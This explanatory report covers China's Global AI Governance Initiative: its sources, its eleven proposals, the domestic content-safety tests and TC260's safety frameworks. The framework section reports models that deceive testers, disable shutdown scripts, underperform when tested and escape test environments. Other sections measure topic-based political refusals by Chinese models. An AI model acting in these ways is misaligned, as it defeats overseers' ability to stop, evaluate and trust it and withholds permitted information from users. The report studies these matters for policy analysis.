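# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Principle of "People-Centered, AI for Good"

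## The Global AI Governance Initiative: origins, text and legal standing

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) is a short statement of principles on how countries should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. China's president, Xi Jinping, announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the partners in China's overseas infrastructure and trade program. The text is about two pages long and is not legally binding. Its two central slogans are "people-centered" (以人为本), meaning that AI should serve human wellbeing, and "AI for good" (智能向善), meaning that countries should develop AI lawfully and without misuse. China has since used the Initiative as the reference point for its AI diplomacy. That diplomacy led to the treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China ratified in November 2026.

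### The announcement and its timing

Xi (2023) launched the Initiative in *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, which announced eight steps in support of the Belt and Road program. The fifth step, on science and technology, included only one sentence on the Initiative, after a pledge to raise the number of joint laboratories to 100.

China's Foreign Ministry set out the substance the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The remarks list the core components as the two slogans, equal treatment of countries, testing by level of risk, rules based on consensus (with talks on a UN institution) and help for developing countries. They omit sovereignty, privacy, bias, ethics and governance technology, which take up five of the eleven proposals in the full text. The choice probably gives a fair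 idea of what Beijing most wanted foreign governments to notice.

A day earlier, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had tightened export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them, citing China's military modernization in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.

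The grievance behind the Initiative was older than that week, although the timing helped the message and the Initiative can be read as an answer to one or both. The text opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and Xi rejected "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling" in the same speech. But the American rules updated controls from October 2022, and Chinese diplomats had been making the same complaint for about as long. *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office on 26 September 2023, had already attacked "small yard, high fence" trade policies and remarked that "sound governance of artificial intelligence is lacking".

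### Where the wording came from

Very little of the text was new in October 2023. It draws on at least five earlier Chinese documents and in places repeats whole sentences from them.

The oldest is the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, published it in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan was an industrial strategy to make China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. It called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase that reappeared in 2023 with "equitable" added. It also called for China to promote new international AI organizations, six years before Xi's speech.

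The Initiative borrows wording directly from eight governance principles that a state expert committee issued on 17 June 2019. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contains the same aim of raising humanity's common wellbeing on the premise of social security, and the same list of stages at which bias can enter an AI system. The phrase "theft, tampering, disclosure, or other illegal collection or use of personal information" also reappears in the Initiative almost unchanged. The 2019 principles do not contain the slogans "people-centered" or "AI for good".

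The Global AI Governance Initiative takes its framework from an earlier document on data security, the Global Data Security Initiative, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed on 8 September 2020. Stanford's DigiChina project, commenting on its *Translation* (2020) of the announcement, traced the principles to "cyber sovereignty", China's doctrine that each state governs the internet within its borders, and identified American surveillance and cross-border data demands as the targets. The official text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), opens with general remarks on technology and an appeal to weigh development and security equally. It then welcomes governments, companies and individuals to join in, and introduces its proposals with the sentence "To make this happen, we would like to suggest the following". The 2023 AI text follows the same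 order and repeats that sentence word for word.

"People-centered" entered this line of documents on 25 September 2021, when the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee published a fuller code, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The 2017 plan does mention "people-centric development thinking", but in a passage on Chinese living standards. The norms also require that AI always remain under human control. The code's American translators noted that the committee had not specified any enforcement measures or penalties.

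The phrase "AI for good" came last. On 16 November 2022, as Xinhua (2022) reported from Geneva, China submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper followed up an earlier one on military AI, which helps explain the venue. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) is the first of the five documents to use both slogans, which appear side by side in one sentence. It is also the closest in wording to the Initiative on ethics, tiered risk management and opposition to "exclusive groups". Two scholars at Tsinghua University, Zhu and Chen, had already used "AI for good" a few months earlier in *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*.

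### A place among Xi's global initiatives

The Foreign Ministry presented the Initiative as part of a larger program whose overall goal is a "community with a shared future for mankind", an idea Xi first put forward in Moscow in 2013. According to the State Council Information Office, the fates of all countries are now so intertwined that they should cooperate across differences of political system, without forming blocs. The office also uses the idea polemically, contrasting it with "universal values" defined by a handful of Western countries.

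Under this heading Xi had launched three initiatives in eighteen months: on development in September 2021, on security in April 2022 and on civilization in March 2023. In *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, Zhang Dongdong (2024), a lecturer at Dalian Maritime University, treats the AI text as a concrete application of all three. Zhang's summaries of the initiatives show what the AI text took from each. The Global Security Initiative supplied the call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in the opening paragraphs. The "common values" of humanity, which the text says AI should conform to, are a theme of the Global Civilization Initiative, and the passages on sustainable development match the Global Development Initiative.

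The Chinese government had outlined the plan in February 2023, eight months before the forum, as part of its security program. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) listed twenty priorities for cooperation, including an international mechanism for AI with standards and norms "based on extensive consensus".

### The text

The official English version, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), begins with three paragraphs of general argument. The first describes AI as a source of great opportunities and unpredictable risks, and its governance as a task for all countries. In the second, China asks states to give development and security equal weight and to build open and fair mechanisms through dialogue. In the third, China calls for information exchange and common standards, and invites companies, researchers and individuals to take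 part. Eleven proposals follow, unnumbered in the original.

| No. | Subject | Proposal in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People-centered AI | Develop AI to increase human wellbeing, and use it against problems such as climate change |
| 2 | Sovereignty | Obey other countries' laws when supplying them with AI; do not use it to manipulate opinion or interfere in their affairs |
| 3 | AI for good | Respect international law and humanity's "common values"; prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals; be prudent with military AI |
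| 4 | Equal rights | Let every country develop and use AI; share knowledge and open-source technology; form no exclusive groups |
| 5 | Risk and control | Test AI by level of risk, apply tiered and category-based management, and keep AI under human control |
| 6 | Law and privacy | Build up laws gradually; protect personal privacy and data |
| 7 | Fairness | Avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender |
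| 8 | Ethics | Put ethics first, with guidelines, reviews and clear accountability |
| 9 | Participation | Decide by consensus, step by step, with respect for national differences |
| 10 | Governance technology | Develop technical tools for governing AI, including AI itself |
| 11 | Developing countries | Give them a stronger voice and more help; discuss an international AI institution within the UN |

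The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, differs from the English in a few legally relevant places. Under the Chinese text, a supplier of AI to another country should accept that country's legal jurisdiction and obey its laws, while the English includes only the duty to obey its laws. The Chinese condemns only "malicious" (恶意) obstruction of other countries' AI development, but the English omits that qualifier. The English "must" in the proposal on AI for good carries no extra force, since the Chinese uses the same word (应, "should") there as in the proposal on people-centered AI.

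**Privacy.** The sixth proposal calls for gradual lawmaking and opposes the theft, tampering, leaking and "other illegal collection and use" of personal information. The text sets no standard of its own for what is illegal and leaves that to each country's law. It also omits broader provisions from the earlier documents. The 2019 principles included an individual's right to know and to choose, with a way to withdraw permission for the use of personal data. China opposed mass surveillance of other states in its 2020 data initiative, and the 2021 norms required consent.

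Zhang Xin, an expert quoted by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, sees the proposal as part of a gradual worldwide move from soft law (ethics codes, technical standards and voluntary pledges) to a mix of soft and binding rules. This is a fair description of the direction, but it gives no timeline.

**Fairness.** Under the Initiative, developers should avoid discrimination at every stage, from data collection and algorithm design to the finished product. The list covers several stages because a system can be unfair for several reasons. A face-recognition program may fail on one ethnic group because its training pictures include few members of that group, or because someone later uses it for a purpose its designers never tested. The drafters took the stages from the 2019 principles and added the categories of people. They included no measure of bias and no remedy for people who suffer from it.

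**Ethics review.** Under the eighth proposal, which nearly copies a passage in the 2022 position paper, states should write ethical guidelines, assign responsibilities and set up a system of review. Chinese practice makes the meaning of "review" clearer than the Initiative does. In March 2022 the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). Under a passage reproduced in lecture slides from TU Wien, an institution's own ethics committee must approve research that involves people or laboratory animals, and an institution without the means to form a committee must entrust the work to another one. The slides compare this with the institutional review boards of American universities. China has since applied the approach specifically to AI in measures of 2 April 2026, which are available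 in machine translation on the blog b2fxxx (2026).

**Consensus.** The ninth proposal, on decision by consensus, may have the largest practical consequences of these five. In UN practice, consensus means that no state objects, so a single government can hold up a rule it dislikes. The text also calls for a "gradual approach" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Together these terms protect a state whose rules on speech or surveillance differ from its neighbors', and they make strict global rules unlikely soon. Companies, researchers and civil groups may contribute, though the text leaves open whether they would have any say in the decision.

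**AI to govern AI.** The Global AI Governance Initiative calls on states to develop technology for governance and "encourage the use of AI technologies to prevent AI risks". It gives no examples, but a program that screens a chatbot's answers for dangerous instructions would qualify, as would one that detects fabricated video. Such programs could check millions of outputs a day, far more than human inspectors could read. But they can also fail, and the Initiative includes no requirement to test them.

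### Legal standing

The Initiative creates no obligations. It lists eleven proposals that China "would like to suggest", and there is no agreement for states to sign. The text contains no definitions, deadlines or reporting duties, and it creates no body to judge compliance.

Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked him to circulate it under five items of the General Assembly's agenda, from technology for development to biological weapons. The UN distributed it on 30 October as document A/78/565. The document number means only that China's view was put on record; the Assembly did not have to debate or vote on the text before it was issued. On 17 November 2025, China also submitted the Initiative's opening and proposals, unchanged, to a panel of the UN's science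 and technology commission. The cover page of the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) carries a disclaimer that the views are the contributor's own.

A comparison with China's 2020 data initiative shows that this looseness was deliberate. In the 2020 text, China asked other states to confirm the commitments through bilateral, regional and international agreements, and it later issued joint data-security initiatives with the Arab League and with the Central Asian states. The AI text keeps the earlier document's opening formulas but omits that request.

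The text has had a more definite use inside China. SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standardization for European standards bodies, reported on an early November 2023 meeting of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. At the meeting, Gao Lin, a bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed that standards writers treat the Initiative as a guiding framework and that officials promote it at major events and in international exchanges. The Initiative's vocabulary can therefore reach companies through technical standards, which are far more detailed than its eleven proposals, though this does not make the Initiative Chinese law.

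### First reactions

Most of the early praise came from Chinese state media, and some of it was only loosely about AI. Five days after the announcement, Wang and Zheng (2023), in *Commitment to peace stressed in Xi's speech*, quoted foreign experts who admired the speech as a whole. China Daily (2023) then published a commentary on the Initiative itself on 15 November. Asia News Network republished it a week later as *AI for good* (2023), under a line commending the "people-centered vision" that the Initiative's text puts first. In December, an opinion piece in the state weekly Beijing Review (2023) argued that China was "setting a precedent" by building ethics into its institutions. Its example was the 2021 code, which has no penalties and is better evidence that China drafted ethics rules early than that those rules had results.

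SESEC's analysts were less enthusiastic. They found the Initiative consistent with China's long-standing emphasis on security and control over new technology, and acknowledged its cooperative spirit on shared standards. But they also thought China would benefit from its promises to developing countries, through possible economic gains, particularly in the Global South, and a stronger claim to lead those countries.

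## What "people-centered, AI for good" asks of AI

The Initiative's two slogans come from its first and third proposals, which set the goals AI should serve. Each proposal is only a few lines long. Some of the English terms suggest more than the Chinese original does.

### "People-centered"

In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the first proposal makes increasing "the wellbeing of humanity" the goal of AI development. It attaches two conditions, "ensuring social security" and "respecting the rights and interests of humanity".

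"Social security" here means the safety of society, not pensions. The term in the Chinese original from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is 社会安全, which for Chinese officials includes public order. The Chinese text also gives the goal as humanity's *common* wellbeing (共同福祉), but the translators left out "common."

The second condition reads 人类权益, literally the rights and interests of humankind. The Initiative never uses 人权, the usual Chinese term for human rights. The difference is easy to miss in the rough translation in American legal scholar Larry Catá Backer's blog post *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024) ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance"), which has "human rights and interests".

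Human rights belong to individuals, who can claim them against their own government. It is much less clear who could claim a right that belongs to humankind. The Initiative does consider individuals to some extent, since the sixth proposal protects personal privacy and the eighth mentions the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups". But none of the eleven proposals gives a person a claim against a state that uses AI on them.

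"People" therefore means everyone in general, and the Initiative gives no rule for cases where people's interests conflict. Suppose a city cuts crime with a camera network that tracks every passer-by. The city government could defend the network as good for common wellbeing and the safety of society. A resident who objected would have to rely on the privacy proposal, which leaves the standard to national law.

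The phrase 以人为本 appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese work on statecraft, which advises rulers that the people are the foundation of the state and that a state is secure when its foundation is in good order. The Communist Party took up the phrase in 2003 under Hu Jintao, who made it the core of his "Scientific Outlook on Development", a doctrine that aimed to correct the social and environmental costs of rapid growth. Since 2015 Xi has preferred 以人民为中心, which is also translated as "people-centered". His term 人民 means "the people" as a political body, which the Party says it represents, while 人 can mean any human being, so the older phrase was probably the better choice for a text addressed to foreign governments.

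### "AI for good"

Under the third proposal, countries should obey applicable international law, keep AI development in line with humanity's "common values" and prevent misuse. These values, which Xi listed at the United Nations in 2015, are peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Chinese officials hold that each country may practice democracy in its own way, so both one-party and multiparty states can claim to comply.

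The clause on misuse covers terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals, but not governments. The passages on military AI and foreign interference do apply to states, but nothing in the Initiative directly addresses a government that misuses AI against its own citizens.

The slogan 智能向善 (literally "intelligence toward good") may have begun as a translation. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held an "AI for Good" summit since 2017. The draft paper *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University (2024), uses the Chinese phrase for the summit's collection of model projects. It also quotes a Chinese-French declaration of May 2024 that prints "AI for good" in brackets after the phrase. But there was also a Chinese model, the motto 用户为本，科技向善 ("users first, technology for good"), which the technology company Tencent adopted in 2019.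 It has almost the same structure as the Initiative's pair of slogans. This evidence is indirect and does not settle who coined the phrase.

The wording has since changed. In his Shanghai speech, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) called on countries to develop AI "for the positive and for good". The Chinese is 向上向善, which the newsletter Sinocism translated as "uplifting and good" in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026). The phrase was already in use in Chinese media policy. In April 2016 Xi used it to describe the online culture he wanted, and in the same sentence called for core socialist values to nourish society. Regulators used it in their 2023 rules on generative AI to describe the content they wanted to encourage. The new slogan is thus closer to China's content policy than the old one was, though few foreign listeners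 are likely to notice.

The speech also went further than the Initiative in how it applied the common values. The 2023 text applies them to the *development* of AI, which is something people do. In 2026 Xi said that "we must shape the values of AI" with them, which is much closer to what AI researchers call alignment, or making a system's own behavior match people's intentions or values.

### How Chinese scholars read the principles

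Chinese commentators mostly read the two principles as being about safety and fair access for countries, and say little about individual freedom. Two essays in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* are examples. In one, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, argues that people-centered AI is inseparable from risk prevention, which for Li means asking both whether the technology is safe and what ethical problems it raises. Li wants more detailed management rules, especially on content, and warns against a winner-takes-all outcome that would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

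Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sees risk prevention as the Initiative's main purpose. Lang adds that risk is partly subjective, since a country with strong defenses may not feel threatened by something that alarms a weaker one. On this view, each state sets its own AI policy as a matter of sovereignty, and global governance has to build a common standard from those policies. Lang does not explain what should happen when the policies conflict.

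More recent comments stress inclusion. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, told state television that many developing countries worry about AI that represents their languages and cultures poorly. The interview appears in CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), published by a governance center at Fudan University. In *AI for good, co-creating the future*, the center's director, Chen (2026), calls the Initiative "systematic, practical and workable guidance" but concedes that countries still understand AI ethics and security differently.

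### From values to test questions

China's domestic guidance is far more specific. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, effective 15 August. Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

The Party announced these twelve values in 2012. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are goals for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are for individuals. The Initiative's "common values" also include democracy, freedom and, in slightly different words, justice, but not patriotism.

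Article 4 also bars services from generating certain content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to Gu and colleagues, providers had completed 117 such filings by April 2024.

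In February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, turned Article 4 into a test in a document numbered TC260-003. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document lists 31 risks. Eight of them fall under the heading of content that violates core socialist values, and these are Article 4's prohibitions, slightly rearranged. There is no separate test for any of the twelve values, so a company has to show only that its chatbot avoids the prohibited content, not that it promotes friendship or freedom.

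A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the committee document as the main reference on 1 November 2025. CSET (2026), which translated it under the same title, finds more detail than in an earlier draft but doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. The main thresholds did not change:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
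|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a company runs both refusal tests on full banks of 500 questions. The model must refuse at least 475 questions in the first bank, so it may wrongly answer up to 25. It may also wrongly refuse up to 25 in the second. If the company uses the minimum sample of 300 questions for each test, the model may make up to 15 errors on each. There are two tests because a model that refuses everything would pass the first but fail the second.

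The pass marks apply to each bank as a whole, so a model can pass while failing completely on one risk. The must-refuse bank needs only 20 questions on each of 17 risks. A model could answer all 20 questions inciting ethnic hatred, refuse the other 480, and pass with 96%. A model can also pass by luck in a small sample. One that wrongly answers 7% of must-refuse questions in general would still pass on a random 300 about one time in ten.

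The must-answer bank has to include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so companies cannot block everything about China. The standard does not supply the questions, so each company writes its own and decides, with the regulator in mind, whether a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 belongs in the history section or among the questions to refuse. The training-data standard that accompanies these tests treats censorship of criticism of Party rule as part of safety, as CSET notes in its introduction to the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

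### How Chinese models answer political questions

Researchers outside the regulatory system have measured the results. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Party, and human reviewers read 128 answers in Chinese from four models. Each model handled the questions differently. Answers from Qwen and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known model families, mostly repeated propaganda, while a GLM model from the company Zhipu was largely factual.

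Of eight models that answered factually in English, six refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, accurately answered all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The Chinese models also tended to refuse by topic, even when the question was as neutral as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", which looks more like censorship than caution about harm. Microsoft's Phi-4, by contrast, refused more as the wording became more extreme.

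*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will assist with influence operations. Chinese models refused more often than most Western ones. To check whether this reflected good safety training, the researchers gave 19 models 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than ten percentage points compared with other political material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83%) than with harmless political ones (70%). The researchers concluded that censorship explained part of the two Chinese labs' results.

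Refusal counts need careful interpretation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) likewise found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. But Claude and GPT also refused more often in Chinese, and some refusals occurred only because the model did not know the person. None of these studies shows that the national standard caused a particular refusal. However, the topics that the models avoid match the list in Article 4 closely enough that the domestic rules are the most likely explanation.

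### The European Union, UNESCO and the United States

The EU also uses the language of people-centered AI. Article 1 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights that the EU's Charter gives individuals. The Act also restricts governments by banning social scoring and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. People can complain to a regulator, and some of those affected by high-risk systems can demand an explanation. China's Initiative has no counterpart to these provisions, though a fairer comparison may be with China's domestic laws, which give individuals some rights over their personal data.

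UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is more similar to the Initiative, since both are global and non-binding. Its first value is respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity, and it states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. China was among the 193 member states that adopted it in November 2021, two years before China published the Initiative, which contains no explicit human rights language.

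American policy under President Trump starts from a different concern, ideological bias. An executive order in January 2025 called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and another in July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The United States is also turning political values into requirements for models, but the July order applies to government purchases, while China's rules cover every generative AI service open to the public on the mainland.

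### Can Chinese rules fill in a global target?

An engineer could not train a model on the third proposal as it stands, because it does not rank the values it lists. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best arguments for a region's independence. Freedom and democracy seem to support answering, but a government that fears unrest would cite peace and development to justify refusing. A developer could defend either choice under the proposal.

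The natural reply is that principles are supposed to be general and that more specific rules supply the content. Gu and colleagues describe Chinese practice this way, with standards that cover the country's ethical and legal requirements and set "specific ratios". SESEC reported a November 2023 proposal that standards writers use the Initiative as a guiding framework, which suggests the same approach.

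This reply works for China, where the tests show that a state can turn a political value into something measurable. It is weaker for the Initiative. The Interim Measures came out three months before the Initiative and cite Chinese statutes as their basis, so the content of the tests did not come from the two principles. Another government could endorse "AI for good" and write a test that fails any model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen.

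China does not formally ask other countries to adopt its rules. Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and the Initiative's second proposal requires suppliers to follow the laws of the countries they sell to. Some Chinese rules, such as the ban on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, would make little sense in countries without that system, such as Brazil. Gu and colleagues cite SeaLLMs, Alibaba's language models for Southeast Asia, as an example of adapting to local languages, customs and law, although two of the paper's four authors work for Alibaba.

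In practice the separation is less clear. Chinese companies release many models for anyone to download, and if a company trains one model for use at home and abroad, it may refuse the same questions in both places. A Kenyan student who gets no answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is then subject to a Chinese limit that no Kenyan law requires, and the Initiative has no rule against this. The models' answers differ between English and Chinese, which suggests that the limits only partly carry over to users abroad.

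In DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2026 collection of expert comments, DigiChina editor Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would put cultural diversity above its own political preferences. She cites Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters. Costigan finds it hard to imagine China supporting that project, even though it fits Xi's call for AI that does not erode "the uniqueness of cultures".

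Other countries could adopt the method more easily than the content. A regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta could keep the format of two question banks and the 95% threshold, but write its own questions and use them to test both Chinese and American models.

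## Keeping AI under human control and managing it by risk level

The Initiative's fifth proposal says states should test AI by level of risk and apply tiered and category-based management, which means stricter rules for riskier kinds of system. It also says "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that build AI, should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not define the risk levels or specify who must be in control.

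"Control" has at least three meanings in Chinese AI documents. An operator controls a system if they can correct it or switch it off. A state controls a technology if it can decide who supplies it and what it may produce. Humanity controls advanced AI as long as no system can act against human wishes on a large scale and resist attempts to stop it. State control does not guarantee operator control. A government could decide which chatbots its citizens may use, and one of them could still keep running after its operator tried to shut it down.

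The fifth proposal is mainly about control by operators, since it makes developers responsible for keeping AI under human control. The word "always" suggests that the drafters also had control by humanity as a whole in mind. Other proposals, on sovereignty and supply chains, deal with control by the state.

### Three editions of a safety framework

Most of the detail comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), had the stated purpose of implementing the Initiative. It divided risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. It also mentioned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Geopolitechs' *China Releases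 Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this edition as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it added a third category, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. A medical chatbot could pose all three kinds of risk. It might invent a dose (inherent), a criminal might use it to forge prescriptions (application), and medical students who relied on it might never learn to diagnose (derivative).

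The second edition also took loss of control more seriously. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the subject and recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 suggested "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off, for "extreme situations". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted by China Daily, called the change a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

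The current edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, came out on 14 September 2026. Its main additions concern AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and "embodied" AI such as robots. The preface describes AI as already showing a "self-accelerating" tendency, with models that optimize and improve themselves. It raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five governance principles.

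Loss of control now appears in all three risk categories. Under derivative risks, TC260 mentions AI that escapes human control altogether. Under application risks, it describes agents that start cyberattacks on their own to finish a legitimate task. The inherent risks include models that deceive their testers or refuse instructions. The committee cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse on tests when they recognized they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

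These cases expose a weakness in the 2025 advice. One-click control fails if the model interferes with the switch, and test results are unreliable if the model changes its behavior because it is being tested. TC260 acknowledges that such behavior creates new difficulties for interrupting and evaluating AI.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are even harder to control. The committee notes that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. The Initiative's fourth proposal favors open-source AI and the fifth calls for keeping AI under human control at all times, but a developer cannot switch off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Version 2.0 proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from these models, a response Sheehan and Singer consider unsatisfying.

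The new edition also uses "control" to mean a state's control over its access to technology. It lists "certain countries" that use export controls to cut others off from chips and software among the risks to the supply chain. TC260 thus treats both a company's inability to stop its agent and a country's inability to buy chips as AI safety risks. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so the combination is more natural in Chinese than in English.

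Companies would assess their own compliance, third parties would verify it and regulators would make spot checks, according to Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). But the Framework depends on testing, and in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center of the Cyberspace Administration, concedes that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

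### Grading a system

Since version 2.0, the Framework has graded risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The five risk levels, in SESEC's translation, are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard that sets out a procedure for grading AI applications by risk. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting, task and capabilities, then judges how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The draft lists risks in five domains, and the strictest applicable level decides the overall grade.

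For example, a system might rank emergency patients by urgency in 200 hospitals, with no nurse checking the order. The grades below are illustrative, since judgments of likelihood and severity would depend on hospital data.

| Domain | What could go wrong | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attack takes the system offline and staff return to paper | 2, moderate |
| Information | Medical records leak | 3, considerable |
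| Physical world | A patient with a heart attack waits too long and dies | 4, major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Nurses lose the habit of judging urgency themselves | 2, moderate |
| Ethics | The system underrates symptoms that are more common in women | 3, considerable |

The system gets an overall grade of 4 rather than the average of 2.8, so good scores in four domains cannot hide a deadly risk in the fifth. If the hospitals had a nurse confirm every ranking and this lowered the physical risk to 2, the overall grade would fall only to 3, because the privacy and ethics grades would not change. To lower its grade, a company has to work on its worst domain first, and then on the next worst.

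### The EU's tiers, and what is binding

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on a list of high-risk ones. It requires disclosure for some others, including chatbots, and places few or no requirements on most of the rest. Emergency triage is on the high-risk list, so the example system would be high-risk whether it was used in one hospital or 200. Under the Chinese approach, the number of hospitals matters, so the risk grade reflects actual danger more closely but is also easier to dispute.

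The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. This is operator control, as in the fifth proposal. Separate rules address humanity's control by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 includes loss of control among those risks.

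The two approaches differ most in legal force. A company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027 for uses like triage. TC260's Framework has no penalties. Even in its final form, the grading standard would only be recommended, and a grade of 4 does not yet create any particular duty.

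The Framework still matters to companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says that although it is not compulsory, regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. China Briefing similarly says that officials often use recommended standards to judge compliance with binding laws. One such law, the Personal Information Protection Law, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

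China's binding AI rules have so far mostly protected state control. Sheehan and Singer identify concern about politically sensitive content as the main reason for the rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Human control over advanced AI has much weaker legal backing. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, and the 2026 edition supports this view by describing innovation and development as the "first priority".

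However, Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organizations to help write the grading standard, and the public draft followed within ten months. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the first to treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees a wider move from broad principles to operational duties in China's July rules on ethics, agents and humanlike AI.

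### Weapons that nobody can stop

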